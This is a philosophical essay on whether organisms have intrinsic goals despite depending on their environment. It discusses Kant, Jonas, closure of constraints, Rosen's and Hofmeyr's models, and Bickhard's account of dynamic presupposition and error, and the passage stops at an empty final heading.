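# Intrinsic goals in living systems and their dependence on the environment

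## What would it mean for an organism to have a goal of its own?

Teleology is the explanation of something by the end or goal it serves. People explain tools this way when they say that a knife has a sharp edge because its maker wanted it to cut. Biologists often explain organisms this way too, for example when they write that a bacterium swims in order to reach food. But nobody made the bacterium for a purpose, and philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether such explanations of organisms are literally true or only a convenient way of talking.

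Many philosophers and biologists now think that every organism literally has at least one goal that comes from within it, namely its own continued existence. The obvious objection is that very little about an organism comes purely from within. It lives on food, water and light that it did not make, it inherits its makeup from its ancestors, and its surroundings affect nearly everything it does. Defenders of this view therefore need to explain how a goal can come from within something that depends so heavily on what lies outside it.

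An extrinsic goal is one that something outside a system gives it, as a maker or user gives a knife the goal of cutting. An intrinsic goal is one that the system's own organisation sets, without needing a designer, user or observer. If a knife's owner starts using it as a paperweight, its goal changes even though the knife is physically the same. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a study of how current philosophy of biology uses and departs from Immanuel Kant, explains that an artefact's purpose is extrinsic because the idea of the whole that guided its making exists in the maker's mind.

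### What a thermostat leaves out

A thermostat is a harder case, because it does something. Set to 20 degrees, it might switch the heater on when the room falls below 19 and off when it rises above 21. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer, until the temperature recovers. This looks much like pursuing a goal. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, defines a system as having a goal if it holds some variable within a range and brings the variable back when something pushes it out. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of regulation as the usual explanation of goal-directedness among researchers who treat living things as information processors.

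The definition has merit because an observer can check it by experiment, it does not refer to minds, and it applies both to cells, which hold their acidity and salt content within limits, and to heating systems. But it does not account for where the range comes from. A heating system's controller compares the measured temperature T with the setting S and acts on the difference, S − T. This loop determines how T will move, given S, but it does not determine S. The device regulates equally well when set to 5 degrees or 35, even though people in the room would find either uncomfortable. An observer can therefore use the definition to find out which range a system holds, but not who or what set that range, which is what distinguishes an intrinsic goal from an extrinsic one.

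Generating the setting inside a thermostat is not enough to give it a goal of its own. A manufacturer could fit a chip that picks a new temperature at random every morning. No person would then choose the setting, but it would still be odd to call 18 degrees the thermostat's own goal, since nothing happens to the thermostat if the room stays at 12. Adding another controller to adjust the dial does not help either, because the same question comes up about that controller's setting. All these devices lack a connection between the range they maintain and the thing that does the regulating.

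A living cell has that connection. The machinery that keeps its acidity, salt and energy supply within limits consists of proteins and membranes, and these last only as long as the limits roughly hold. If the regulation fails for long enough, the regulator falls apart. Nobody could turn a cell's "dial" to an arbitrary value and leave the cell working as well as before. This is a reason, at least, for thinking that the range belongs to the cell. (It is not yet a proof. One can grant the connection and still ask why falling apart should count as a failure, when it might be just one more thing that happens to cells.)

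### Living away from equilibrium

The physical condition of cells explains why the connection exists. A cell is far from equilibrium, which means that it lasts only while energy and matter flow through it, whereas a knife in a drawer lasts without any such flow. The cell's components decay, and it must constantly do physical work to repair and replace them. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with enzymes, which steer the reactions that build a cell's large molecules, including new enzymes. The whole cycle runs on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. The quantity of each enzyme can vary, but only within bounds that keep the metabolism running, and if the metabolism stops renewing itself, the cell dies. To do all this work, the cell needs an outside source of energy that it can use up, such as food or light.

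Writers on organisms often use the word "autonomy" to mean that a system produces and maintains, by its own activity, the conditions it needs to exist. An organism can only do this by taking things in and giving things off, so autonomy cannot mean independence from the environment. If it did, a pebble would be more autonomous than a bacterium, and sealing a bacterium in an empty jar would make it more autonomous, even though it would starve. An organism that was completely physically independent of its surroundings would be at equilibrium, and therefore dead.

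A system can be far from equilibrium without being autonomous. Like organisms, candle flames and hurricanes last only while matter and energy flow through them. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish living systems from these because living systems manufacture themselves. A cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, whereas a flame does not make its wick. The distinction is not sharp, because a flame does maintain one of the conditions it needs when its heat melts and vaporises the wax that fuels it. But a cell maintains a great many such conditions, which also help maintain each other.

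### Both cause and effect of itself

The idea that organisms differ from artefacts by making themselves goes back at least to 1790, when Kant asked in the *Critique of Judgement* what would justify calling anything in nature a purpose. He first argues that being useful to something else is not enough. Pine trees grow well in the great tracts of sand that a retreating sea left across northern Europe, but the movements of the sea fully explain the sand. Snow protects crops from frost and lets people travel by sledge, but it does not follow that snow falls for the sake of either. Grass feeds the ox and the ox feeds people, but this gives the grass a purpose only if someone has already shown that people ought to exist. Kant calls this kind of usefulness relative purposiveness, and asks whether anything has inner purposiveness, which would belong to a thing considered by itself.

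Kant's provisional answer, in section 64, is that a thing is a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". He gives the example of a tree, which produces another tree of the same species, so that the species goes on producing itself. A tree also produces itself as an individual by growing. Kant stresses that growth is more than accumulating material, because the tree first turns its raw material into a kind of substance that nature outside the tree cannot supply. Finally, the parts of a tree maintain one another. The tree produces leaves, the leaves sustain the tree, and stripping them repeatedly will kill it. Kant grants in passing that the raw constituents come from outside, so his account includes dependence on the surroundings from the beginning. He credits the tree with separating and recombining those constituents.

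Section 65 draws two requirements for a natural purpose from the example. Its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. A watch meets the first requirement, since each wheel has its shape and place because of the watch it belongs to. It fails the second because a watchmaker outside the watch produces its parts. One wheel moves another but does not produce it, and a watch does not replace a missing wheel, repair itself or build other watches. In an organism, the parts produce one another and thereby produce the whole.

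After describing organisms in this way, Kant denies that anyone can show purpose to be a real cause in them. His only clear case of a whole being responsible for its own parts is one in which somebody thinks of the whole beforehand. For example, an owner builds a house because he expects it to bring in rent. The cause is his idea of the rent, which he has before he builds, rather than the future rent itself. Nobody can find such an idea in a tree, so Kant holds that the concept of a natural purpose is "regulative" and not "constitutive", meaning that it guides research but does not establish what the causes in the object are. Anatomists have to ask what each organ is for, because they would discover very little otherwise, but they may not conclude that a purpose put the organ there. In section 75, Kant similarly distinguishes the claim that a cause with intentions produced certain things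 from the claim that human beings can judge those things only as if one had.

According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, Kant never quite stopped modelling purpose on artefacts, and he took the mutual production of an organism's parts to presuppose a design for the whole. The organisational account grounds an organism's goals in the way its parts maintain one another. Its defenders treat this mutual production as an ordinary causal process that doesn't presuppose a design. If this works, Kant described organisms correctly but drew a more cautious conclusion than he had to. The account still faces Kant's problem, though, because it has to explain without a design why the whole is the purpose of what the parts do and not merely the result.

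### Needful freedom

The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Jonas, a student of Martin Heidegger, approached the same problem through metabolism. He worked out the central idea during the Second World War, in letters to his wife. *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944* starts from what makes a thing the same thing over time. A lump of matter is the same lump if one can trace it along an unbroken path through space. An organism does not stay the same in this way, because it must keep exchanging its matter with its surroundings to stay alive. Jonas concludes that an organism's identity consists in continually producing itself. Living form, he writes, "has itself for a goal". If the exchange stopped, the organism would soon cease to exist, even though most of its atoms would still be there.

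In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, explains that an organism does not depend on any particular matter, but survives only if it can constantly renew the matter it consists of. Metabolism is responsible for both the freedom and the need. A stone has neither, because it requires no supplies and cannot exchange its matter and remain the same stone. In Jonas's view, the freedom increases as life becomes more complex. A plant's roots and leaves touch the nutrients they absorb. An animal is separated from its food, so it can pursue one source or another, but it needs senses to detect the food, a drive to set out and the ability to move. Franzini Tibaldeo, in *From Dualism to the Preservation of Ambivalence*, adds that for Jonas an organism's existence is a task and not a given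 fact. This is probably the most useful part of the idea for an argument about goals, since one can fail at a task.

Jonas's account has weak points. Marcos criticises the use of the word "freedom" for organisms in general and notes that Jonas leaves out reproduction. The candle flame is again a problem, because it too keeps its form while matter streams through it. In the letters, Jonas answers that a living form actively draws matter in and builds itself from it, rather than passively letting it flow through. That seems right, but the distinction depends mostly on the word "actively", and it would be better to replace that word with a description of what makes what.

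In the 1944 letters, Jonas also makes a much larger claim: life and mind cannot have arisen blindly, so matter must have tended towards them all along. His point about metabolism does not depend on this. Jaeger and colleagues, who cite Jonas on the fragility of organisms, explicitly reject any goal for evolution or the universe as a whole. The smaller idea about metabolism is the one that lasted. Hverven (2021) describes Jonas's reading of metabolism as a central inspiration for enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains the mind through the activity of living bodies.

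### From self-maintenance to a goal

The main subject of the 2024 paper is how organisms pick out what is relevant to them in a world with far too many features to attend to. Goals come into it because nothing can be relevant to a thing for which no outcome is good or bad. The authors therefore need to show that even the simplest organism has a goal, without assuming that it has intentions or awareness. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

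1. The environment is necessary. An organism has to draw on sources of energy and matter outside itself, and without them it cannot exist.
2. Within that environment, the organism's organisation maintains itself. Its components produce and repair one another in a closed circle of dependence (the authors call this closure of constraints), so the upkeep comes from inside even though the supplies do not. For this reason the organism does more than react to outside events.
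3. This organisation "dynamically presupposes" its own future states. Roughly, what the organism does now can succeed in maintaining it only if certain conditions also hold later.
4. Continuing to exist is therefore the organism's primary goal. What the organism produces is itself, so the producer and the end of the production are the same thing.
5. Algorithms have no such goal. Someone else defines the task and starts the run, and the algorithm pursues nothing on its own.

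The first two steps are broadly ordinary biology. Step 3 brings in the future, though Jaeger and colleagues insist that no future state acts on the present. Step 4 is the contentious one. Steps 1 to 3 describe what an organism does and requires, and step 4 adds that the organism is aiming at something in doing this. A follower of Kant could accept the description and treat the aim as a useful way of thinking about it. Jaeger and colleagues answer with a minimal standard of success, which is that the right thing for an organism to do is whatever keeps it alive. They argue that this establishes only one goal, and that a full account of how organisms act would also have to cover their dealings with their surroundings.

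Step 5 needs a further premise, because even if organisms acquire a goal by maintaining themselves, something else might acquire one in another way. The authors' premise is that a system that cannot perish, or at least suffer strain or damage, has no reason to act. They also argue that no computation can fully capture an organism, but one could reject this separate claim and keep steps 1 to 4.

### Three kinds of dependence

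Step 1 treats the environment as a source of supplies, but organisms also depend on it in other ways, and these kinds of dependence are easy to confuse. A thermostat, for example, gets its current from the power company and its setting of 20 degrees from the householder, and it switches on and off in response to the room's temperature. The power company supplies the current, but that does not mean it chose the setting.

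The paper's example, a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient, has counterparts to all of these. The bacterium depends on the sugar for matter and energy. This kind of dependence seems compatible with having an intrinsic goal, just as a baker who feeds a painter doesn't decide what she paints.

The bacterium may also depend on something outside it for the origin of its goal. Jaeger and colleagues write that bacteria came to distinguish what is good for them from what is bad through trial and error over countless generations. That sounds much more like the householder setting the dial. If natural selection set the standard by which sugar counts as good, then perhaps the goal is no more the bacterium's own than cutting is the knife's. Or perhaps a goal can be the bacterium's own wherever it came from, just as a woman's love of music can be her own even though she got it from her parents.

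An organism may also depend on its environment for its goal's content and guidance, meaning what it pursues at a given moment and what steers it there. The sugar gradient, for example, determines which way the bacterium swims. More generally, according to the paper, an organism's goals, possible actions and affordances (the opportunities and obstacles its surroundings present, such as an open door that a person can walk through) continually shape one another. The paper rejects the conclusion that the surroundings direct and the organism merely follows, on the grounds that outside the laboratory there is not always much food at the top of a sugar gradient. A bacterium can follow the gradient perfectly and still starve. If following the gradient were its whole goal, that bacterium would have succeeded, yet most people would say it had failed. But that judgement already assumes that the purpose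 of the swimming was survival, which a critic of step 4 disputes.

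## How can an organism be open to its environment and still determine itself?

A bacterium growing in sugar water builds itself entirely from molecules it takes in. If its surroundings supply all its matter and energy, it isn't obvious what the bacterium itself determines. Defenders of the organisational account answer by distinguishing the matter and energy that flow through an organism from the structures that control the flow. Matter and energy enter from the environment and return to it, but the structures, they argue, form a closed circle because each exists partly because of others in the circle.

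The psychologist Jean Piaget combined openness and closure in this way in 1967, and the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela built on his idea in the 1970s in their theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory never made clear what exactly is closed, so almost any circular chain of events might seem to qualify. Their own definitions are precise enough to check against a cell.

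### Processes and constraints

A process, in their sense, is any change that alters, uses up or produces something, such as a chemical reaction or the movement of oxygen through the body. A constraint is a structure that channels a process but is not changed by it while the process lasts. For example, a sloping board affects where a ball rolls, but the rolling doesn't change the board.

The formal definition starts with a process that turns A into B and a time scale τ, which is roughly the time that the process characteristically takes. A structure C is a constraint on this process at τ if it meets two conditions:

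1. C makes a difference to the process. What happens to B over the time τ is different when C is acting from when it is not.
2. The process leaves C unchanged. Over the same time τ, the process preserves those features of C that make the difference.

Lactase, an enzyme that splits milk sugar, meets both conditions. The sugar splits much faster when lactase is present, and the enzyme is the same after the reaction as before. During the reaction it binds to the sugar and changes temporarily, and over much longer periods it decays, so it counts as a constraint only at time scales in between. Blood vessels also meet both conditions. They carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse. Although the body grows new vessels, the network hardly changes while the oxygen from one breath travels through it.

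By definition, a constraint does not supply the energy or material for the process it directs, so ATP, the cell's fuel, is not a constraint on a reaction that uses it up. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart also fits this definition, even though it seems to give the blood its energy of motion. That energy comes from chemicals that the heart's muscle cells use up with each beat. The constraint is the heart's architecture, including its fibres, chambers and electrical pathways, which directs the energy into the blood and is practically the same after the beat.

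Constraints also rarely make anything happen that would be physically or chemically impossible without them. Many of the reactions that enzymes speed up would happen without enzymes, but might take centuries. Montévil and Mossio therefore think that a list of a cell's chemical reactions does not explain the cell, because without the constraints, those reactions could occur together in principle but practically never would.

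### From dependence to closure

Since constraints decay, something has to repair or replace them. Suppose that C₁ acts as a constraint at time scale τ₁. Montévil and Mossio say that C₁ depends on C₂ if C₂ acts as a constraint, at its own time scale τ₂, on a process that produces the features C₁ needs to act as one. Lactase, for instance, depends on both ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins, and the messenger RNA that specifies the order of the amino acids. A bacterial ribosome needs about a minute to join the roughly 1,000 amino acids of a lactase chain. This uses up the amino acids but leaves the ribosome and the messenger RNA intact, so both act as constraints on the process.

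A set of constraints has closure if it meets three requirements:

1. Each member depends directly on at least one other member. "Directly" means, roughly, that the other member steers the last step in producing some feature that matters.
2. Each member has at least one other member that depends on it, whether directly or through intermediate steps.
3. The set does not divide into two smaller sets that are each closed. (Otherwise two unconnected bacteria would count as one system.)

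Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with a diagram of five constraints. C₅ helps to produce other constraints, but none of them produces C₅. C₁ is produced by other constraints but doesn't produce any. Only C₂, C₃ and C₄ both produce and depend on other constraints, so they make up the system, while C₁ and C₅ belong to its environment. Closure therefore allows outside constraints to affect the system, as they do in every real organism.

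The definition implies that, unless all the time scales in a loop are equal, some constraints must depend on slower processes and others on faster ones. Suppose that C₂ depends on C₃, C₃ on C₄, and C₄ on C₂. If every constraint depended on a slower one, then τ₃ would be greater than τ₂, τ₄ greater than τ₃, and τ₂ greater than τ₄, which would make τ₂ greater than itself. For the same reason, they can't all depend on faster ones. In bone, for example, a slow process relies on a fast one. The enzyme alkaline phosphatase steers the hardening of bone. Hardening takes much longer than making the enzyme, so the body has to keep making it. No snapshot of an organism could show its closure, because the dependencies only appear over a period long enough to include the slowest of them.

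### A cell with four constraints

A much simplified bacterium that lives on sugar can show how the definitions work together. It has four constraints:

| Constraint | What it channels | What inside the cell makes or maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Transporter, a protein set in the membrane | The entry of sugar | Ribosomes build it, and the membrane holds it in place |
| Lipid enzyme | The conversion of broken-down sugar into lipids, the fatty molecules of the membrane | Ribosomes build it |
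| Membrane | The drifting of molecules out of the cell | The lipid enzyme makes its lipids |
| Ribosomes | The joining of amino acids into proteins | The membrane keeps their components close enough together to assemble |

Sugar, nitrogen, phosphate and salts come in from outside, and waste and heat go out. The cell makes all four constraints. The ribosomes build the lipid enzyme, the enzyme makes lipids for the membrane, and the membrane keeps together the components of new ribosomes. The transporter depends on the ribosomes and the membrane, and by letting in sugar it contributes to everything else at a few steps' remove. The set is therefore closed. (A real cell has a vastly larger set, starting with the DNA and RNA that hold the sequences of its proteins.)

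If an experimenter feeds this cell sugar that contains a heavy form of carbon, nearly all the carbon in the membrane will eventually come from that sugar, but the cell will still have made the membrane. If the experimenter instead adds finished lipids to the water, and they slot into the membrane by themselves, the membrane no longer depends on the lipid enzyme, so the cell's loop is no longer closed. Both supplies come from outside, but the sugar is raw material for the cell's own constraints, whereas the finished lipids replace the work of one of them.

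Real organisms make only some of the constraints they need and rely on their surroundings for others. Humans, for example, can't make vitamin B12, which some of their enzymes need to work. The vitamin takes part in the reactions without being used up, so it is closer to an imported piece of a constraint than to raw material. The 2015 definition allows this because each constraint must depend on at least one other in the set but can also depend on things outside it. So an organism determines itself only in part.

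### Work, and who makes the makers

In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) list eight notions of closure proposed between 1952 and 2015. They warn that people often confuse closure with feedback loops or biochemical cycles. A heating system has feedback but not closure, because its controller, boiler and pipes constrain the flow of heat but none produces any of the others. Montévil and Mossio place their own version between the ideas of the theoretical biologists Stuart Kauffman and Robert Rosen.

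Kauffman's idea starts from engines. Fuel that burns in the open air only gives off heat, but fuel that burns inside a cylinder can push a piston. Getting work out of energy therefore takes constraints, such as the piston and the cylinder walls, and making constraints also takes work. For an engine, that work happens in a factory, but a cell uses some of the work it gets from its constraints to build those same constraints. Kauffman calls this a work-constraint cycle. In the simplified bacterium, for example, enzymes would channel the breakdown of sugar into producing ATP, and ATP would then power the building of new enzymes. Without energy from outside, the cycle would stop. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think the cycle is a real advance but point out that it doesn't specify how the constraints relate to one another, which is what closure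 adds.

Rosen approached the problem through mathematics. He represented an enzyme as a map f from a set A of starting materials to a set B of products, written f: A → B. In terms he borrowed from Aristotle, A is the material cause of B, or what B comes from, and f is the efficient cause, or what brings B about. But enzymes decay, so something has to produce f. Rosen added a second map, Φ, which takes products from B and turns them into f. If Φ decays too, it needs a maker of its own, and so on without end. Rosen's solution was to require that the system itself produce everything in it that acts as an efficient cause. He called such a system "closed to efficient causation" and held that all organisms, and only organisms, are closed in this way. (He also drew a conclusion about what computers can simulate, but the idea of closure doesn't depend on it.)

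Rosen used algebra to show that the regress could stop. Each possible Φ would turn a product b, already in the cell, into a particular enzyme, Φ(b). If no two versions of Φ would turn b into the same enzyme, then Φ can be worked out from the enzyme it made. In that case b defines a map from enzymes back to their makers, and this map can serve as the missing maker of Φ. But working out which Φ made an enzyme is different from chemically producing that Φ. Biochemists have had trouble finding anything in a cell that does what Rosen's third map is supposed to do.

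In 2021, the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr published the fabrication-assembly model as an alternative that real cells could carry out. In the fabrication part, enzymes and ribosomes make building blocks and join them into protein chains. In the assembly part, each new chain must fold into the right shape, and often combine with other chains, before it can do anything. The fluid inside the cell makes this possible because it has the right acidity and salt content and contains proteins that help others fold. Transporters in the membrane maintain the fluid's composition. The enzymes and transporters are themselves folded chains, so the process makes the proteins it depends on. Hofmeyr avoids the regress because no protein needs its own maker. The same ribosomes build every chain, following different sequences stored in nucleic acids, and the same fluid lets them all fold.

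Rosen's standard is stricter than Montévil and Mossio's because he required the system to make all of its efficient causes. Imported vitamin B12 would be a problem for his standard unless he could treat it as a raw material. Montévil and Mossio's 2015 definition fits such cases better, but it doesn't limit how many constraints an organism can import and still count as determining itself.

### The water cycle

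Water also moves in a cycle. It evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea in rivers. Each stage exists partly because of the others and so indirectly helps to bring itself about again. According to Mossio and Bich, the philosopher Georg Toepfer concludes that non-living cycles of this kind are teleological too. This would be uncomfortable for the organisational account, because if circular dependence is a good reason to think that bacteria have goals, it seems an equally good reason to think that rivers do.

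Mossio and Bich reply that the water cycle and a cell are different kinds of circle. In the water cycle, each thing turns into the next, as when rain uses up the cloud it falls from. The shape and slope of the ground are mainly what steer the water without being used up, and the cycle does not make them. One can describe the cycle completely as a chain of transformations under outside conditions. In a cell, the circle also includes the structures that steer the transformations, such as ribosomes, which build enzymes without turning into them.

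One might object that rivers carve valleys and so affect the slopes that guide them. Mossio and Bich accept this, but answer that water would still circulate if no river ever changed its bed. A cell, by contrast, would die if it stopped making its membrane. So their test is whether a system could exist without producing its constraints, not merely whether it affects them. This test seems principled, since it applies to any system and isn't defined in terms of life.

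Applied consistently, though, the test may let in more than they intended. Water vapour, the gas that contributes most to the greenhouse effect, slows the escape of heat from the Earth without being used up, so it seems to meet both conditions for a constraint. The warmth helps to keep the seas liquid and evaporating, which replaces the vapour that falls as rain. On a planet that would freeze over without its vapour, the water cycle would be maintaining a constraint that it needs to exist. It would still lack closure, since closure requires each constraint to depend on another constraint in the set, and here a single constraint supports its own production. But the water cycle would then differ from a cell because the cell has many constraints that produce one another, and no longer because the water cycle makes none of the constraints it needs.

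Flames and hurricanes raise the same problem. The philosopher Mark Bickhard argues that a candle flame maintains itself, because it vaporises its wax, keeps itself hot enough to burn, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry off waste gases. Other researchers think that outside conditions fully determine what such patterns do. Mossio and Bich report that the question remains unsettled, but they accept that if flames do constrain themselves, then flames have intrinsic goals in a minimal sense, even though their parts have no functions.

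This is a large concession, because it means that, on their view, a system has a goal because it constrains itself, and closure is only the elaborate form that self-constraint takes in organisms. Someone who finds it absurd that a candle flame has a goal must therefore either deny that flames constrain themselves or require more than self-constraint for a goal.

### Does the whole organism control anything?

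Saying that an organism determines itself suggests that the organism as a whole controls what its parts do. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that the control always lies with particular parts. For example, a small group of neurons in the brain largely controls a mammal's daily rhythms, even though these look like something the whole animal does. In yeast, a subset of genes and proteins regulates the cell's progress through the stages of growth and division.

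DiFrisco and Gawne also make an argument about experiments. To find out whether X causes Y, a biologist changes X and looks for a change in Y. Biologists can change a cell's acidity or remove one of its proteins, but they can't change the whole cell while leaving its parts alone. Crushing a yeast cell or moving it elsewhere affects everything in it indiscriminately. So no experiment could show that the whole, rather than some part or property, regulates a given process. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that such statements about the whole system may be convenient but are not well-formed causal claims.

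The science writer Philip Ball disagrees with DiFrisco and Gawne. A circuit in an insect's brain may start a movement, but it relies on other regions and organs to supply information and carry the movement out. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball suggests that such a circuit acts "for" the whole insect. He is right that the circuit couldn't do much alone. But DiFrisco and Gawne can describe the cooperation as many parts affecting one another, and saying that the circuit acts for the whole insect already assumes that the insect has goals for the circuit to serve.

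A better reply is that closure never required the whole to act on its parts. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, had already argued that constraints can maintain one another collectively without the whole causally affecting its parts, although they left open whether it might sometimes do so. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, gives this answer to DiFrisco and Gawne directly. In the organisational account, the whole is the network of relations between the constraints, so saying that a part depends on the whole means that it depends on the other parts in the network. DiFrisco and Gawne themselves regard it as a defensible kind of holism to say that a cell's parts depend on one another in maintaining the cell.

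Experiments can test this version one link at a time. Disabling the lipid enzyme in the simplified bacterium should make the membrane deteriorate, and if the membrane leaks badly enough, ribosome production should fail too. Each experiment changes a part, and together they could establish that the dependencies form a closed set. But "self-determination" now means only that certain constraints jointly produce one another, with no additional self in charge of them. Some defenders still use stronger language. Virenque and Mossio, for example, call the "mutual determination between the whole and its parts" the fundamental feature of a natural agent. If they mean anything beyond the network of relations, DiFrisco and Gawne's objection applies again.

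Cuciniello thinks an objection from the philosopher Thomas Teufel is more serious. If a whole is just the sum of its parts, then an organism that has replaced some of its parts is strictly speaking a different whole. In that case, nothing is both the cause and the effect of itself, as Kant said a natural purpose must be. An earlier thing just causes a later and slightly different thing, which is ordinary mechanism. Cuciniello answers that the pattern of relations among the constraints stays the same while the material changes. This answer works well for an adult animal that keeps itself going from day to day, but less well for a caterpillar that turns into a moth, since many of the relations change too. Cuciniello considers that problem unsolved.

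### A definition or a way of building models

So far, closure has looked like a definition, and critics have searched for things that fit it but shouldn't. The philosopher Justin Garson describes a gas leak in a laboratory that keeps going because it knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it. Knocking people out helps the leak persist, but hardly anyone would say that this is its function. The full definition of closure can probably exclude this example, because the gas prevents people from repairing the hole but doesn't produce it. Still, critics can keep inventing new cases for defenders to exclude with further conditions.

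A recent proposal is to judge closure as a general strategy for building models of living things. The example for this kind of theory is Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine, which leaves out almost everything about actual engines to make clear how heat and work are related. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. On this reading, closure is less precise so that it can be more general, and it is neither surprising nor very damaging that it also fits a few odd cases. Researchers then add detail for the system they want to study. Montévil, the cancer researcher Ana Soto and colleagues did this for breast cells growing in a three-dimensional mesh of fibres. They described how the cells constrain one another, both directly and by rearranging the fibres around them, and they could vary these constraints more widely than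 would be possible in a living body.

Some of what Montévil and Mossio write fits this proposal. They decline to discuss whether closure is necessary and sufficient for something to be a biological system, and they admit that every description of it is partial, because nobody can list all the constraints in an organism. But they also present closure as a kind of causation in organisms, and an argument for intrinsic goals needs this stronger claim. If closure were only a helpful simplification, a follower of Kant could say the goals that rest on it are too. Carnot's engine suggests that a highly simplified model can still capture something real, since no actual engine can exceed the efficiency he calculated for the ideal one. For closure, the equivalent evidence would be experiments showing that the constraints in a cell fail when the others stop producing them.

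## How can a present organisation presuppose a future state?

Closure of constraints describes how the parts of a cell depend on one another, but a goal normally lies in the future. If a bacterium swims in order to stay alive, its survival comes after the swimming and may not come at all, so that survival can't be what causes it to swim. Defenders of intrinsic goals therefore need a relation between what an organism does now and its later states that doesn't involve causes running backwards. The relation also can't require the organism to picture the future, because bacteria have no minds. Jaeger and colleagues rely on such a relation when they write that an organism's organisation "dynamically presupposes" its future states. The idea comes from Mark Bickhard, who developed it from a simple point about physics.

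### Atoms, flames and bacteria

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, starts by asking why anything lasts. An atom can last for billions of years, even in isolation, because only energy above some threshold can break it up. A flame or a cell can't survive isolation, because something has to keep it away from equilibrium. Some processes are maintained entirely from outside, such as a chemical reaction that continues only because an experimenter's pumps feed fresh chemicals into the vat. A candle flame helps keep itself away from equilibrium, and Bickhard calls such a process "self-maintenant".

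But a flame can only burn, so it has no other activity to switch to when the wax runs low. Bickhard contrasts it with a bacterium, an example he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar around it gets more concentrated. If the concentration falls, it tumbles and then swims in a new direction. Swimming helps to maintain the bacterium when it is heading up the gradient but works against this when it is heading down, so neither swimming nor tumbling would be right in all conditions. By switching between them, the bacterium keeps maintaining itself as conditions change. Bickhard calls it "recursively self-maintenant", meaning that it maintains its own ability to maintain itself.

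In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard says this requires a way of telling conditions apart, at least two activities that can help maintain the system, and a connection that switches between the activities according to the conditions. The system also needs structures that change slowly enough to stay fixed during the switching, and metabolism is the upkeep of these structures. A thermostat can switch but does not maintain its own structures. Bickhard also imagines a cell with a complex metabolism that only ever "burns" sulphur and cannot switch to another activity. For Bickhard, autonomy comes in grades, with the flame near the bottom, the sulphur cell higher up and the swimming bacterium higher still.

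### What delivering oxygen presupposes

In Bickhard's account, an activity serves a function for a system if it helps to keep that system away from equilibrium. Whether it can do this often depends on something else. Blood can deliver food and oxygen to the tissues only if it circulates, and it can circulate only if something in the heart's position pumps it. The delivery therefore presupposes the circulation, and the circulation presupposes the pumping. (Bickhard also uses this to explain what it is for an organ to have a function even when it fails to perform it. A failing heart still has the function of pumping because the rest of the body presupposes that something there will pump.)

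In general, a process dynamically presupposes whatever conditions enable it to help maintain the system. These conditions may be inside the system, like a working heart, or outside it, like the oxygen in the air that the lungs need.

The conditions that an activity presupposes may also lie in the future. A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient spends energy now. It gets the energy back only if there is still sugar when it arrives, it can still take the sugar in, and there is nothing poisonous there. Much of what happens inside a cell is similar. Ribosomes building a new transporter use up fuel and amino acids straight away, but the transporter is useful only if the membrane is intact when it gets there and the cell then survives long enough to let in some sugar. In this case the present activity presupposes a later state of the same cell, which is what Jaeger and colleagues mean.

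Whether a cell's present activity succeeds can depend on later conditions, even though those conditions do not influence the activity itself. Suppose that two bacteria are exactly alike at noon, in identical surroundings, and that a minute later an experimenter pours bleach over one of them. At noon their ribosomes are doing the same thing for the same reasons. The bleach does not change that, but it affects whether the activity succeeds in maintaining the cell. Similarly, a cheque written on Monday may clear only if there is money in the account on Friday, but Friday's balance does not cause anyone to write the cheque.

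A cell's organisation and the kind of world it is in determine what its activities presuppose, and whether those presuppositions are true depends on later events. It matters to Bickhard that the cell's present organisation helps determine what is presupposed, because one of his objections to theories that ground functions in ancestry is that ancestry is not part of an organism's present state.

### Swimming towards the wrong thing

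Since a presupposition can be false, an organism's activity can be in error. Suppose the bacterium meets a gradient of a substance that fits its sugar receptors but that it can't digest. It would swim up the gradient as it would for sugar, and starve at the top. This wouldn't be a malfunction, because its receptors, switch and swimming apparatus would all have worked normally. The swimming would have failed because it presupposed food that wasn't there.

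Bickhard draws the stronger conclusion that presuppositions are the most primitive form of representation, because they can be true or false of the environment, and that richer forms develop out of them. He adds that an organism can sometimes discover its own errors. If it starts an interaction that doesn't go in a way its internal processes are ready for, its presuppositions have proved false, and this can affect what it does next.

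The imitation sugar shows that a bacterium can be in error without detecting it. Its receptors bind more and more of the substance, so its switch responds as it would to real sugar. Only the lack of food could reveal the mistake, and to react to that, the bacterium would need a further mechanism that is sensitive to its energy supply. The argument for intrinsic goals requires only that error be possible, so one can accept the argument while doubting that a swimming bacterium represents anything.

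Here, "presuppose" means only that an activity will not help to maintain the system unless certain conditions hold. Although the word is usually used of people, it does not imply here that the bacterium wants, expects or represents food, or that the conditions will probably hold.

It also does not establish that maintaining the system is a goal. Rust eats through a car only if the weather stays damp, so one could say that rusting "presupposes" damp weather, but nobody thinks that rusting has a goal. Bickhard would reply that an activity presupposes only the conditions under which it is appropriate, and that it is appropriate when it helps a system far from equilibrium continue to exist. This definition excludes rust, but it takes for granted that continued existence counts as success, and that norm needs its own defence.

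### Acting on a forecast

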